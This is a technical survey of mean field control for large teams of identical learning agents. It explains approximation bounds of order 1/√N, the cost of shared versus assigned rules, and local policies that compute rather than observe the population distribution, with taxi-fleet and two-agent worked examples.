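# Mean field control for large teams of learning agents that cannot see the global state

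## Large cooperative teams, the global state and the mean field limit

Mean field control (MFC) is a method for deciding how a large team of identical agents with a shared objective should act. It replaces the team with an infinite population, so the planning problem concerns one typical agent and the distribution of the others. The name comes from statistical physics, where a mean field represents the combined effect of many particles on any one of them. Researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), which studies how several agents learn to act from rewards, adopted MFC because standard algorithms become unworkable as teams grow. They have applied it to ride-hailing fleets, traffic congestion, epidemics and robot swarms.

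The method's decision rules usually depend on the agent's own situation and the current distribution of the population. Getting the current distribution to each agent is a problem in practice. Mondal, Aggarwal and Ukkusuri (2022), in *On the Near-Optimality of Local Policies in Large Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of networks of communicating vehicles, where conditions can change faster than anyone can collect network-wide information. The distribution would then be out of date by the time it reached an agent.

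### A team of N identical agents

A team of N agents acts in discrete time steps t = 0, 1, 2, and so on. At each step, agent i has a local state xⁱ, such as the district where a car is waiting, and chooses an action uⁱ, such as staying put or driving to the next district. There are finitely many possible local states and actions. The joint state is the list of all N local states. The population distribution μᴺ gives only the fraction of agents in each local state.

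Two functions complete the model. The transition rule P(x′ | x, u, μ) is the probability that an agent in state x who takes action u moves to x′ when the population distribution is μ. The reward r(x, u, μ) is what that agent receives in that step. Mondal and colleagues also let both functions depend on the distribution of actions, which changes the formulas but not the idea.

This set-up makes two strong assumptions, which Laurière (2025), in *An Overview of Some Extensions of Mean Field Games*, calls homogeneity and anonymity. Homogeneity means that P and r are the same functions for every agent. Anonymity means that the other agents affect an agent only through their distribution. For example, a driver's earnings may depend on how many cars wait in the same district, but not on which cars they are. The model also requires independence, meaning that once the current states and actions are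 fixed, each agent's next state comes from its own random draw.

A policy π gives the probability of each action, given whatever information the agent has. The team's objective is the average over agents of their expected discounted rewards:

V(π) = (1/N) Σᵢ E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(xₜⁱ, uₜⁱ, μₜᴺ) ]

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 per cent of its undiscounted value. Some authors minimise costs instead of maximising rewards, which is equivalent.

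### What symmetry saves

If every agent saw the joint state, the team could act as a single decision-maker facing a Markov decision process (MDP), a problem in which the next state depends only on the present state and action. But with 50 agents, each with ten local states and two actions, this MDP has 10⁵⁰ joint states and about 10⁶⁵ combinations of joint state and joint action. Q-learning, the standard algorithm for estimating the long-run value of each combination, has to visit them all. *Mean-Field Controls with Q-learning for Cooperative MARL* (Gu, Guo and colleagues, 2020) accordingly gives a bound on the data Q-learning requires that grows exponentially with the number of agents, N.

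Most of those joint states differ only in which agent is where, and in a symmetric team this does not affect the available rewards. A planner therefore only needs to track the number of agents in each local state. There are 59 choose 9 ways, about 1.3 × 10¹⁰, to spread 50 interchangeable agents over ten states, which is nearly forty orders of magnitude fewer than the number of joint states. For a fixed set of local states, this count grows as a power of N rather than exponentially.

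*Learning with Linear Function Approximations in Mean-Field Control* (Bayraktar and Kara, 2024) describes an MDP whose state is the population distribution of the finite team, and cites a theorem that its optimal value equals the optimal value under full information sharing. Each agent can carry out the optimal plan using only its own state and the distribution.

But those rules may have to differ between agents. In an example from Bayraktar and Kara, two agents each choose whether to be in state 0 or state 1 at the next step, and the team does best when they are in different states. Both start in state 0. If one agent has the rule "go to 0" and the other "go to 1", the team succeeds at once. If both must follow the same rule, they land in the same state at least half the time, even if they randomise. A symmetric policy, in which all agents share one rule, is therefore strictly worse here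 than the best asymmetric policy.

### The infinite population

Suppose that N agents in the same example want to split evenly between the two states, and each tosses a fair coin. The fraction in state 0 has a standard deviation of 1/(2√N), which is about 7 percentage points for 50 agents and 0.7 for 5,000. In an infinite population, exactly half the agents end up in each state without anyone assigning roles.

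This is the law of large numbers, and it applies to the general model too. If all agents follow the policy π and the current distribution is μₜ, the fraction of agents that arrive in state x′ is an average of N independent yes-or-no outcomes. The randomness of that average vanishes as N grows, and the distribution then obeys a deterministic equation:

μₜ₊₁(x′) = Σₓ Σᵤ μₜ(x) π(u | x, μₜ) P(x′ | x, u, μₜ)

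To find the fraction of the population in state x′ at the next step, we take the fraction in each state x, split it by the actions that the policy prescribes there, move each part according to the transition rule, and add up what arrives in x′.

As an example of the equation, say 80 per cent of a fleet waits downtown and the rest in the suburbs. Under the policy, each downtown car tries to leave with probability 0.25 and each suburban car stays. Because of traffic, an attempt to leave succeeds with probability 1 − μ(downtown)/2, which is 0.6 at the start. The downtown share therefore falls to 0.8 × (1 − 0.25 × 0.6) = 0.68. At the next step there is less traffic, so attempts succeed with probability 0.66 and the share falls to about 0.57. The starting distribution, the policy and the transition rule determine the population's path.

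Probabilists call the underlying result propagation of chaos. Agents who affect one another only through the distribution become independent as the population grows to infinity. However, Carmona and Laurière (2026) stress in *Mean Field Reinforcement Learning* that common noise, meaning random shocks that hit all agents together, keeps the distribution random even when the population is infinite.

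Without such shocks, the team's problem becomes a deterministic MDP of an unusual kind. Its state is the distribution μ. Its action is an entire decision rule h, which assigns action probabilities to every local state at once. The reward is the population average r̄(μ, h), and the update equation, written for short as Φ(μ, h), supplies the next state. Gu and colleagues show that the value Q(μ, h) of applying h now and acting optimally afterwards satisfies the usual recursion of dynamic programming:

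Q(μ, h) = r̄(μ, h) + γ max over h′ of Q(Φ(μ, h), h′)

One cannot write such a recursion over the agent's own state alone, because the value of being downtown depends on how many other agents are there. The state of the limit problem is μ, so an optimal policy for that problem takes μ as a second input.

In the mean field limit, the size of the state description no longer depends on the number of agents, N. With ten local states, nine numbers describe the distribution, whether the team has 50 members or 50,000. These numbers vary continuously, so a learning algorithm has to approximate over a continuous space instead of a long finite list. Gu and colleagues did so with kernel regression, which estimates the value at one distribution from values at nearby ones. On a network congestion problem, their algorithm outperformed existing MARL methods once the team had more than about 50 agents. For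 a finite team, the loss from using the limit policy shrinks in proportion to 1/√N under suitable continuity conditions.

### Three things called the global state

Writers on large teams mean different things when they say that agents "cannot see the global state", but "global state" often means the joint state. Yang (2026), in *Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning without Synchrony*, uses the term this way and rejects the global state as a summary of the population because it lists every agent individually and so grows with N.

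Others are referring to the population distribution, which is the fraction of the team in each local state. Mondal and colleagues mean that an agent must know this distribution when they write that mean field policies require global information. The distribution contains far less information than the joint state, but an agent with only a local sensor has no more direct access to it than to the joint state.

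"Global state" can also mean an environment variable that belongs to no agent, such as the weather over a fleet of drones. Mondal, Aggarwal and Ukkusuri (2023), in *Mean-Field Control based Approximation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, call this a non-decomposable global state, because it cannot be broken down into local states. In their model, every agent observes the variable, and a policy takes it as an input along with the local state and the distribution. If the variable evolves randomly, it affects the whole population together and acts as common noise.

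Mean field control requires the population distribution and, if the model contains one, the shared environment variable, but never the joint state. In a team of N agents, the population distribution μᴺ is random. The limit problem replaces it with μ, a deterministic sequence that can be calculated from the model. The theory derives a policy using μ, but running that policy in the ordinary way requires measuring μᴺ.

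### Mean field games and neighbour averaging

Two other methods have nearly the same name. One, the mean field game, also has an infinite population of identical agents, but each agent pursues its own reward. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent gains by changing only its own behaviour. In Laurière's account, an agent in the game takes the path of the population as fixed and finds its best response, and equilibrium requires that this response, adopted by everyone, reproduces the same path. In mean field control, the path changes with the policy, and the planner takes that change into account. Carmona, Delarue and Lachapelle (2012), in *Control of McKean-Vlasov Dynamics versus Mean Field Games*, trace the difference to the order of two operations. Optimising for each player first and then letting the population grow to infinity leads to the game, while taking that limit before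 optimising leads to the control problem.

A game's equilibrium and a team's optimum can differ a good deal. Suppose commuters choose between a wide road that always takes an hour and a narrow road that takes as many hours as the fraction of commuters on it. The narrow road is never slower, so self-interested drivers all take it, and everyone travels for an hour. A planner would send half of them each way, which gives an average of 45 minutes. The ratio of the two average travel times, here 4/3, is called the price of anarchy. Results about equilibria in mean field games therefore cannot substitute for results about teams.

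The mean field Q-learning in *Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2018) is even further away. It writes an agent's Q-function, which depends on every agent's action, as an average of pairwise terms, one for each neighbour. It then replaces each neighbour's action with the neighbours' mean action. The first-order errors cancel because deviations from a mean sum to zero, and the remaining terms are bounded under a smoothness condition. The agent then learns Q(s, a, ā), where a is its own action and ā is its neighbours' mean action.

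The "mean field" here is an average of actions over a neighbourhood, not a distribution of states over the population. The method still takes the state s of the whole system as an input. Each agent also has its own reward. Yang and colleagues set the method in a non-cooperative game and prove that it converges to the values of a Nash equilibrium. Their proof makes the strong assumption that every one-step game met in training has an equilibrium that is either a global optimum or a saddle point. The survey *Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) accordingly discusses the method under non-cooperative games. A different Yang adds that the mean action does not exist when some agents do not act at a step, whereas the distribution of states always does.

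### Why teams with local information need an approximation

The general model for computing the best rules for agents that cannot see the joint state is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, define it by a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, transition probabilities and a common reward that depend on all the actions, and a separate stream of observations for each agent. A local policy maps an agent's history of observations to an action. The task is to find the combination of local policies with the highest expected total reward over a finite number of steps.

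An agent with two possible observations and two actions can have 2,046 different histories over ten steps, which gives about 10⁶¹⁶ deterministic local policies to search. A single agent with partial information can compress its history into one probability estimate of the hidden state. *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) identifies the lack of such an estimate, in general, as a central difficulty for teams. What an agent should do depends on what its teammates will do, which depends on histories the agent has not seen.

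Bernstein and colleagues proved that the problem is complete for NEXP, even with only two agents. NEXP is the class of problems that a computer can solve in exponential time if it may also guess. The corresponding problem for an MDP is solvable in polynomial time, and for one agent with partial observations it is complete for PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Since P and NEXP are provably different, no algorithm solves every Dec-POMDP in polynomial time. Bernstein and colleagues think the worst case most likely takes doubly exponential time, but they did not prove this.

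The proof turns a tiling puzzle into a team problem. The environment privately shows each of two agents one square of a huge grid, and each must name a tile for its square without knowing the other's. The team avoids a penalty only if tiles on the same square match and tiles on adjacent squares fit together. To avoid the penalty for every pair of squares, both agents' policies must encode the same valid tiling of the entire grid, so finding good local policies is as hard as solving the puzzle.

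It is less clear how much of this applies to a mean field team. If agents see their own local states and nothing else is hidden, their combined observations reveal the joint state. Bernstein and colleagues show that this special case is still NEXP-complete for three or more agents, but their theorem covers teams with arbitrary, asymmetric rules. According to *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011), the problem drops to NP-complete when each agent's transitions and observations are independent of the others. Mean field teams lack that independence, since P depends on μ, but they are symmetric and large. For that reason, Cui, Hauck and colleagues (2023) treat them as a tractable special case of the Dec-POMDP in *Learning Decentralized Partially Observable Mean Field Control for Artificial Collective Behavior*.

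Practitioners usually respond to the hardness with centralised training with decentralised execution. The algorithm uses global information during training, such as the joint state and everyone's actions. The finished policies need only local information, but this design does not guarantee that they perform well. Mondal and colleagues wrote in 2022 that such methods had succeeded empirically but had no theoretical convergence guarantees, and Carmona and Laurière note that training can still become unmanageable when it depends on joint actions. Mean field control, by contrast, guarantees near-optimal policies, but those policies need global information to run.

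### Near-optimal compared with which policies

A claim that a policy is near-optimal is meaningful only relative to a benchmark class, the set of policies the policy is compared with. Bayraktar and Kara use the most demanding benchmark, in which every agent knows the full history of all states and actions, and different agents may follow different rules. Mondal and colleagues use a narrower class, which contains only symmetric policies that depend on the agent's own state and the population distribution. They present this restriction as a consequence of the agents being identical, but the two-agent example above shows that it can worsen performance in a small team. Cui and colleagues use a still narrower class, comparing their policies with other shared policies based on the same kind of local observations.

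These benchmarks are nested, so a guarantee against the widest class also holds against the narrower ones, but not the reverse. The best local policy can still perform much worse than a team that sees the global state, if the missing information is valuable. The question is therefore how much agents that see only their own local states lose relative to a fully informed team of the same size, and which assumptions about the dynamics, the noise and the agents' prior knowledge make that loss vanish as N grows.

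## What is proved when every agent sees the population distribution

The standard theorems on mean field control assume that every agent sees the population distribution μᴺ at every step. They show how closely N agents track the infinite population when they all follow the same rule, and how little they lose by sharing one rule. Because these losses occur even when agents see the distribution, they are the baseline for judging agents that cannot see it.

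### The 1/√N theorem

Gu and colleagues compare two values of the same policy π. One, V_N(π), is what a team of N agents earns when each agent applies π to its own state and the team's actual distribution. The other, V_∞(π), is what the infinite population earns from the same starting distribution. They prove that there is a constant C, independent of N, such that

|V_N(π) − V_∞(π)| ≤ C/√N

for every policy π in the class they consider. A team with a hundred times as many agents therefore has a guaranteed error ten times smaller.

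The bound holds for all these policies at once, so it also limits how much the team loses by using π*, the one that is best for the infinite population. In the team, π* does at most C/√N worse than in the limit, and any other policy in the class does at most C/√N better than in the limit. So π* falls short of the team's best policy in the class by at most 2C/√N.

The class contains policies that all agents share and that react smoothly to the distribution. Gu and colleagues measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a function can magnify a change in its input. They measure a change in the distribution by adding up the absolute changes in its entries, so moving 10 per cent of the agents from one state to another counts as 0.2. The transition rule has Lipschitz constant L_P and the policy has L_Π, and the reward must be bounded and Lipschitz too. The discount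 factor must be small enough to outweigh the growth of errors from step to step. Under these conditions, C grows only in proportion to √S + √A, where S is the number of local states and A is the number of actions.

### Sampling error and how it spreads

The proof tracks the distance between the team's distribution and that of the infinite population. Both start from the same distribution, so the distance is initially zero. It then grows because the agents in the team draw their moves at random, whereas in the infinite population exactly the expected fraction arrives in each state.

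One step of random draws produces an error of order √(S/N). If N agents each draw one of S states uniformly at random, the expected fraction in each state is 1/S, and the actual fraction differs from it by about 1/√(SN). Over the S states, these differences add up to about √(S/N).

For a general transition rule, Gu and colleagues label each state +1 or −1 and compare the team's average label with its expected value. The largest difference over all labellings equals the distance between the team's actual and expected state distributions. For a single labelling, the team's average is a mean of N independent, bounded terms, one per agent, so its error is of order 1/√N. With S states there are 2^S labellings, and the largest of their errors is bigger than a typical one by a factor of order √S. The resulting bound on the expected distance is √(8 ln 2 · S/N). For two states this is about 3.3/√N,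 roughly four times the actual error when each agent chooses its state by tossing a fair coin. Agents draw at random twice per step, once for the action and once for the next state, and the proof bounds the error from both draws.

The second part of the proof concerns what happens to an error once it exists. If the team's distribution is off by δ at one step, then at the next step it is off by at most Lδ plus the new sampling error, where

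L = (1 + 2L_P)(1 + L_Π).

The 1 in the first bracket accounts for misplaced agents who stay misplaced. The term 2L_P appears because a wrong distribution changes every agent's transition probabilities, and L_Π appears because agents who see a different distribution also choose different actions. If each step adds a new error of at most e, the total after t steps is at most e(1 + L + L² + … + Lᵗ⁻¹). With L = 1.1, this is about 16e after ten steps. Every term is proportional to 1/√N, so the total is too. Since the reward is continuous, this bound on the error in the distribution also gives a bound on the error in the value.

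Both effects are visible in the fleet that starts with 80 per cent of its cars downtown. If the fleet has 100 cars, the downtown share after one step has a standard deviation of about 3.2 percentage points around the expected 68 per cent. An excess of one point after the first step becomes an excess of about 0.92 points after the second, so most of the first error persists. The second round of draws adds an independent error with a standard deviation of about 3.1 points, which brings the standard deviation after two steps to about 4.2 points. With 10,000 cars, these standard deviations are ten times smaller.

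The constant in the theorem is pessimistic. For this fleet, the formula gives L = 2, although errors in the downtown share shrink from one step to the next. L can never be below 1, because the proof uses a worst-case bound at each stage. The proof also treats every reaction to the distribution as magnifying errors, even when the agents react to correct an imbalance.

The rate is better established than the constant. *Continuous-time mean field Markov decision models* (Bäuerle and Höfer, 2023) obtains 1/√N for cooperating agents that move among finitely many states in continuous time. Having finitely many states matters. If an agent's state and action are continuous and together have d dimensions, with d at least 3, the bound on the sampling error in *Quantitative propagation of chaos for mean field Markov decision process* (Motte and Pham, 2022) shrinks only as N^(−1/d). Halving that bound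 takes eight times as many agents in three dimensions and 64 times as many in six.

In Gu and colleagues' congestion experiment, the mean field algorithm had an advantage only in large teams. With fewer than 35 senders sharing the network link, a deep learning method called Deep PPQ did best. This fits the theorem, since the approximation should be poor for small teams. But it is weak evidence about the size of C, because the algorithms also differ in how well they learn.

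### What agents lose by following one rule

Gu and colleagues compare their policy only with other policies that all agents share. The two-agent example from Bayraktar and Kara shows how much assigned roles can reduce the cost. Both agents start at site 0 but should occupy different sites. The cost of a step is the distance between one half and the fraction of agents at site 0, so it is 0 when the agents are apart and 1/2 when they are together.

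With assigned roles, the agents incur no cost after the start. If they instead share a rule and each independently goes to site 0 with probability p, they end up at the same site with probability p² + (1 − p)², which has a minimum of 1/2 at p = 1/2. The lowest expected cost that a shared rule can achieve at the next step is therefore 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.

A shared deterministic rule would be even worse, because the two agents would always end up at the same site and incur a penalty of 1/2. Arabneydi and Mahajan (2020) point out in *Team Optimal Control of Coupled Subsystems with Mean-Field Sharing* that randomising can help a team only if its members must all follow the same rule. Motte and Pham (2019) show in *Mean-field Markov decision processes with common noise and open-loop controls* that in an infinite population, too, the best randomised policy can be strictly better than the best deterministic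 one, which never happens in an ordinary MDP. If the whole population is at site 0 and follows one deterministic rule, all its agents must move together.

The loss from sharing a rule shrinks as the number of agents grows. When N agents each toss a fair coin to choose a site, the fraction at site 0 differs from one half by about 0.4/√N on average, which is 0.8 times its standard deviation of 1/(2√N). The expected cost is about 0.04 for 100 agents and 0.004 for 10,000. An even number of agents with assigned roles would have zero cost, so in this example the loss from sharing a rule shrinks at the same rate as the approximation error.

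The loss does not always vanish. In an example from Arabneydi and Mahajan, n agents must occupy n sites, and the team incurs a penalty K if any site is empty. If each agent is assigned its own site, the team always avoids the penalty. If ten agents each pick a site uniformly at random, they fill all ten with probability 10!/10¹⁰, or about 0.04 per cent, and the chance falls further as n grows. The loss can be arbitrarily large because K can be.

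The example does not contradict the 1/√N theorem because it violates the theorem's conditions. The number of states grows with the team, so the sampling error √(S/N) stays at 1. The cost also jumps from 0 to K when a single agent is out of place. A large team can safely share a rule only if small errors in the distribution have small effects.

### Symmetric policies in the infinite team

Mean field control solves a problem about one representative agent, assuming that all agents follow the same rule and randomise independently. In an infinite team of separate decision-makers, agents could also follow different rules, see one another's states and coordinate their random choices. *Optimality of Symmetric Independent Policies under Decentralized Mean-Field Information Sharing* (Sanjari, Saldi and Yüksel, 2024) proves that the team gains nothing from these extra options.

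They assume that the state and action sets are compact (for subsets of ordinary space, closed and bounded), that the dynamics and the cost are continuous, and that there is no common noise. Under these conditions, the infinite team has an optimal policy that is the same for every agent. Agents randomise independently, and each chooses its actions based only on its own state and the population distribution. No other policy does better, even if it lets every agent know the full history of everyone's states and actions.

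Most earlier authors assumed the symmetry that this theorem establishes. Gu and colleagues allow only shared policies. Arabneydi and Mahajan also impose identical rules, which they say is standard in work on large systems for simplicity, fairness and robustness. Motte and Pham (2019) connect the finite team to the infinite one, but only when all agents apply the same function to their own random shocks and the common ones.

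In *Mean Field Markov Decision Processes* (2021), Bäuerle started with a fully informed team without imposing symmetry, rewrote its problem as an MDP over distributions, and then let the number of agents N grow. According to Sanjari and colleagues, this identified the best achievable value in the limit but did not establish that agents with a shared rule and independent randomisation can reach it, except when the agents' dynamics do not affect one another.

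In an MDP over distributions, the planner can choose "one agent goes to each site" as a single action. The two agents in the example share a rule and toss separate coins, so they cannot carry out that action reliably. The theory still needed a proof that, for general dynamics, this obstacle disappears as the number of agents goes to infinity.

Methods from mean field games do not guarantee the best policy for the team, because they look for policies that no agent gains by deviating from alone. Suppose a team earns 1 if all agents are at site A, 2 if all are at site B, and less than 1 if they are divided. When all are at A, no agent can raise the team's reward by moving alone, but the team would earn more if everyone moved to B.

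The proof by Sanjari and colleagues starts from an optimal plan for N agents and assigns its roles at random. The new plan treats all agents alike, and its cost is the same because the cost depends only on how many agents take each role. In the two-agent example, one coin toss decides which agent goes to which site. Each agent is equally likely to go to either site, but the two choices are perfectly negatively correlated.

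This correlation weakens as the team grows. If N agents are randomly assigned so that they split exactly evenly, the correlation between any two agents' choices is −1/(N − 1). That is −1 for two agents and about −0.01 for 100.

De Finetti's theorem, a classical result in probability, extends the idea to other plans. Random variables are exchangeable if swapping them does not change their joint distribution. Under the theorem, any infinite exchangeable sequence can be generated by drawing a probability distribution at random and then drawing every member independently from it. Sanjari and colleagues use a version for finite sequences to go from N agents to infinitely many. In the limit, the agents' choices are independent given one shared random quantity, the limiting distribution of the population's states and actions. They show that some optimal policy needs no shared randomness beyond the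 observed population distribution, then use dynamic programming to confirm that the limiting policy is optimal.

The same symmetric policy is therefore near-optimal for a large finite team, even compared with fully informed teams whose members have different roles. Sanjari and colleagues do not prove how quickly the error shrinks as the number of agents N grows. Part of the error comes from the law of large numbers and is often of order 1/√N. The rest comes from replacing correlated choices with independent ones, and they leave its rate to future work.

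They describe their result linking the infinite team to the representative agent as the first, to their knowledge, beyond several special cases. That claim needs some qualification, because Motte and Pham's 2022 paper had already dropped the symmetry assumption for finite teams. Their model lets each agent respond in its own way to the random shocks of all the others, and it allows common noise. The team's optimal value still converges to the mean field value at an explicit rate, and a near-optimal policy for the limit yields near-optimal policies for the team.

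Motte and Pham compared the dynamic programming equations of the team problem and the infinite-population problem, and showed that nearly equal equations have nearly equal solutions. Their earlier method, which matched each agent in the team with a copy in the infinite population, does not work when agents follow different rules. The comparison of equations requires Lipschitz conditions, whereas Sanjari and colleagues need only continuity.

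For finitely many states and actions, Bayraktar and Kara give a bound of order 1/√N on the loss relative to a fully informed team that may use any mixture of rules. They also assume Lipschitz dynamics and costs and a sufficiently small discount factor, but no smoothness condition on the policy. Their bound is stronger than that of Gu and colleagues in that it uses a wider benchmark class and applies to policies that change abruptly with the distribution.

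### What the agents need at every step

All these policies take the current distribution as an input. In Gu and colleagues' model, a central controller observes this distribution and assigns a decision rule to each local state. In their experiments, they applied the learned policy to the actual distribution of the N senders.

Arabneydi and Mahajan use the term mean-field sharing for a team in which each agent sees its own state and the distribution, but not the state of any other particular agent. They prove that if all agents follow the same deterministic rule, past distributions add nothing useful, whatever the size of the team. Given the current distribution, every assignment of states to agents that fits it is equally likely, so past distributions give no further information about which agent is in which state. The planner can therefore use the current distribution alone. Arabneydi and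 Mahajan solve an example with 100 coupled subsystems of an electricity grid this way.

Seeing the current distribution can be valuable, as the two-agent example shows when it runs for many steps. Agents who see the distribution can toss coins until they land apart and then stay put. The probability that they are still together halves at each step. With a discount factor of 0.9, their expected total cost after the start is about 0.41.

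Agents that see only their own site cannot tell when to stop. If they share a rule, their positions remain independent and identically distributed, so at every step they are at the same site with probability at least one half. Their expected total cost is at least 2.25, more than five times that of agents that see the population distribution.

Larger teams can use the distribution in the same way. Suppose that 100 agents toss coins and 54 of them land at site 0. If each of those 54 then switches with probability 4/54 and the other 46 stay, four agents switch on average, with a standard deviation of about two. Repeating this correction usually brings the team to an exactly even split within several steps. Without the distribution, the agents do not know which site is too full, so the average error of 0.4/√N remains.

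The agents need a way to get the population distribution while the policy runs. Arabneydi and Mahajan suggest that a base station could measure and broadcast it in a mobile phone network, and the system operator could do the same in an electricity grid. Teams of robots could compute it together by exchanging messages. Arabneydi and Mahajan also extend their method to noisy measurements of the distribution, but every agent must still receive the same measurement. If the problem has several optimal policies, the agents must also agree beforehand on which one to use.

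The broadcast is small, but it depends on where all N agents are now. At every step, the system must collect that information, combine it and send the result to every agent before the next action. A vehicle that acts on an old distribution, or on none, is no longer following the policy that these guarantees cover.

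## Computing the population distribution instead of observing it

A large team can often do without a broadcast of the population distribution, because the distribution is predictable. If each agent can calculate which states its teammates are probably in, it can act on that calculation instead of a measurement. Mondal and colleagues used this idea to construct a policy that requires each agent to observe only its own state. They proved that the loss from using this policy shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of agents.

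Earlier theoretical work on local policies avoided part of the problem. According to Mondal and colleagues, some authors assumed that an agent's reward does not depend on other agents, and others let policies use the states of neighbouring agents.

### The argument

When there is no common noise, the starting distribution, the transition rule and the policy determine the whole path of the limiting distribution. If every agent knows all three, each can compute μ₀, μ₁, μ₂ and so on by itself, and all agents get the same answer. In a large team, the actual distribution μᴺₜ stays close to the computed μₜ. An agent can therefore use μₜ in its policy in place of μᴺₜ, and if the policy varies smoothly with the distribution, its action probabilities will barely change.

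Bayraktar and Kara draw the same conclusion from their own convergence theorem. They write that, without common noise, agents can act near-optimally using only their local states and the initial distribution. Once the agents have agreed on a policy, they do not need to communicate while following it.

The computed distribution is exactly right in an infinite population. In a finite team, the agents know the probabilities of every random draw but not the outcomes, so they cannot respond to those outcomes.

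The argument also relies on the agents being interchangeable. Mondal and colleagues expect a similar result to be hard to prove if different agents interact with different parts of the team, because there would then be no single distribution for all of them to compute.

### From a population-aware policy to a timetable

Let π*ₜ(x, μ) be the optimal policy for the infinite population, which gives the action probabilities for an agent in state x when the distribution is μ. The local version is

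π̃ₜ(x) = π*ₜ(x, μₜ),

where μₜ is the computed distribution. This is an open-loop local policy. The agent still responds to its own state, but it no longer responds to what the population actually does.

The original policy can be the same function at every step because the mean field problem is an MDP whose state includes the distribution. The local version usually has to change over time because μₜ changes, so it amounts to a table of action probabilities for each local state at each step.

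Bayraktar and Kara's model of a taxi fleet is small enough to work through by hand. At each step, a taxi is in either a busy zone or a quiet zone, and it either stays or relocates. Let m be the share of the fleet in busy zones. A taxi that stays in a busy zone will be in a quiet one at the next step with probability 0.2 + 0.7m, because demand runs out faster when more taxis compete for it. A taxi that stays in a quiet zone will be in a busy one with probability 0.2. A taxi that relocates has the same chances as one that stays in the other type of zone.

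If all taxis stay put, the next busy share is

m′ = m(0.8 − 0.7m) + 0.2(1 − m).

For an even starting split, the formula gives 0.5 × 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.325. Applying it again gives 0.321, and the share settles at about 0.320. Any driver who knows the starting split and the transition probabilities can do this calculation without seeing another taxi.

The calculation also works when the policy depends on the distribution. Suppose each taxi in a quiet zone relocates with probability 1 − m, so drivers move more when busy zones are emptier. This probability starts at 0.5, so a quarter of the fleet relocates. Relocating raises a taxi's chance of being in a busy zone from 0.2 to 0.45, which adds 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625 to the busy share. The share at the next step is therefore 0.325 + 0.0625 = 0.3875, and the relocation probability rises to about 0.61. Two more steps give busy shares of 0.451 and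 0.414, with relocation probabilities of 0.55 and 0.59.

Under the local version of this rule, a driver in a quiet zone relocates with probability 0.5 at the first step, then 0.61, 0.55, 0.59, and so on, so the driver needs only this list and a clock.

In a real fleet, the busy share will differ somewhat from the computed one. With 100 taxis, its standard deviation after the first step is about 5 percentage points. If the actual share is 44 per cent instead of the computed 39, a driver who sees it will relocate with probability 0.56, while a driver with the timetable will relocate with probability 0.61.

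These deviations need not build up. If all 100 taxis stay put, the busy share after one step has a standard deviation of 4.5 percentage points around 32.5 per cent. An excess of one point at that step leaves an excess of only about 0.15 points at the next, so the standard deviation stays near 4.4 points however long the fleet runs. For 10,000 taxis it is about 0.44 points.

### Running the local policy

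Mondal and colleagues write the procedure as a loop, Algorithm 2, and every agent runs its own copy. Before starting, the agent receives the trained policy, the number of steps, the initial distribution μ₀ and its own initial state.

At each step, the agent draws an action from the policy, using its own state xₜ and the computed distribution μₜ. It then computes μₜ₊₁ with the update equation for the infinite population and observes its own new state xₜ₊₁. The environment generates this state from the team's actual distribution, which the agent never sees. The agent uses xₜ₊₁ and μₜ₊₁ in the next step.

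The agent's observations never affect its computed distribution. A driver who keeps ending up in quiet zones might reasonably suspect that the busy zones are overcrowded, but the algorithm does not use this evidence.

Updating the distribution takes about S²A multiplications, where S is the number of local states and A is the number of actions. With ten states and two actions, that is 200 multiplications, whether the team has 50 agents or 50,000. The agent must know the transition rule P to do this, but not the reward function, which is used only in training.

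A designer could also run the update in advance and give each agent the resulting timetable. For 100 steps, ten states and two actions, the timetable would contain 1,000 probabilities. The agents would then not need to know P either, although the designer still would.

### How much the team can lose

Theorem 1 of Mondal and colleagues compares two policies in the same team of N agents. One is the local policy π̃. The other, π*_N, is the best policy for the team among those that all agents share and that react smoothly to the observed distribution. The transition rule and the reward may depend on the distributions of both states and actions. The theorem gives

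V_N(π*_N) − V_N(π̃) ≤ C(√S + √A)/√N,

where C does not depend on N. This is the same order of error as in Gu and colleagues' theorem for agents who see the distribution. Replacing the observation with a computation therefore leaves the guaranteed rate unchanged.

The assumptions are also similar. The reward has a maximum size M_R, and the reward, transition rule and policies have Lipschitz constants L_R, L_P and L_Π. The discount factor γ must satisfy γS_P < 1, where

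S_P = 1 + 2L_P + L_Π(1 + L_P)

is a bound on how much an error in the distribution can grow in one step.

In full, the bound is 1/√N times the sum of two terms:

2(M_R + L_R√A)/(1 − γ)

and

(√S + √A) · [2S_R(2 + L_P)/(S_P − 1)] · [1/(1 − γS_P) − 1/(1 − γ)].

The first term comes from random variation in the rewards within each step. The second comes from the gap between the team's distribution and the computed one, which can widen over time. S_R = M_R + 2L_R + L_Π(M_R + L_R) measures how strongly the average reward responds to that gap.

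The number of actions appears because agents choose their actions at random. Even if every agent uses the correct probabilities, the actual frequencies of the A actions in a team of N agents differ from the expected ones by up to √(A/N) in total. This matters if the frequencies affect the agents, for example if traffic on a road slows down according to how many drivers choose it at that moment.

If the population affects each agent's reward and transitions only through the distribution of states, the error improves to order √S/√N. An agent's own action can still affect its own reward and next state. The taxi model meets this condition. With ten states and 100 actions, the factor √S + √A is about 13.2, while √S is about 3.2.

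Mondal and colleagues also tried to remove the dependence on the number of states by assuming that the reward and transition rule do not depend on the state distribution. This did not work, which they take as a sign that states and actions play different roles in the approximation.

### Why the bound holds

The proof compares the two policies by way of the infinite population. Write ε for the largest difference between what a policy earns in the team and what it earns in the limit. Then

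V_N(π*_N) ≤ V_∞(π*_N) + ε ≤ V_∞(π*) + ε = V_∞(π̃) + ε ≤ V_N(π̃) + 2ε.

The inequalities work as they do for agents who see the distribution. The equality in the middle is new, and it holds because the computed distribution in the infinite population is the actual one, so the local policy π̃ produces the same actions as π* and earns exactly as much. Computing the distribution instead of observing it therefore causes no loss in the infinite population, and the whole loss comes from approximating the finite team by that population.

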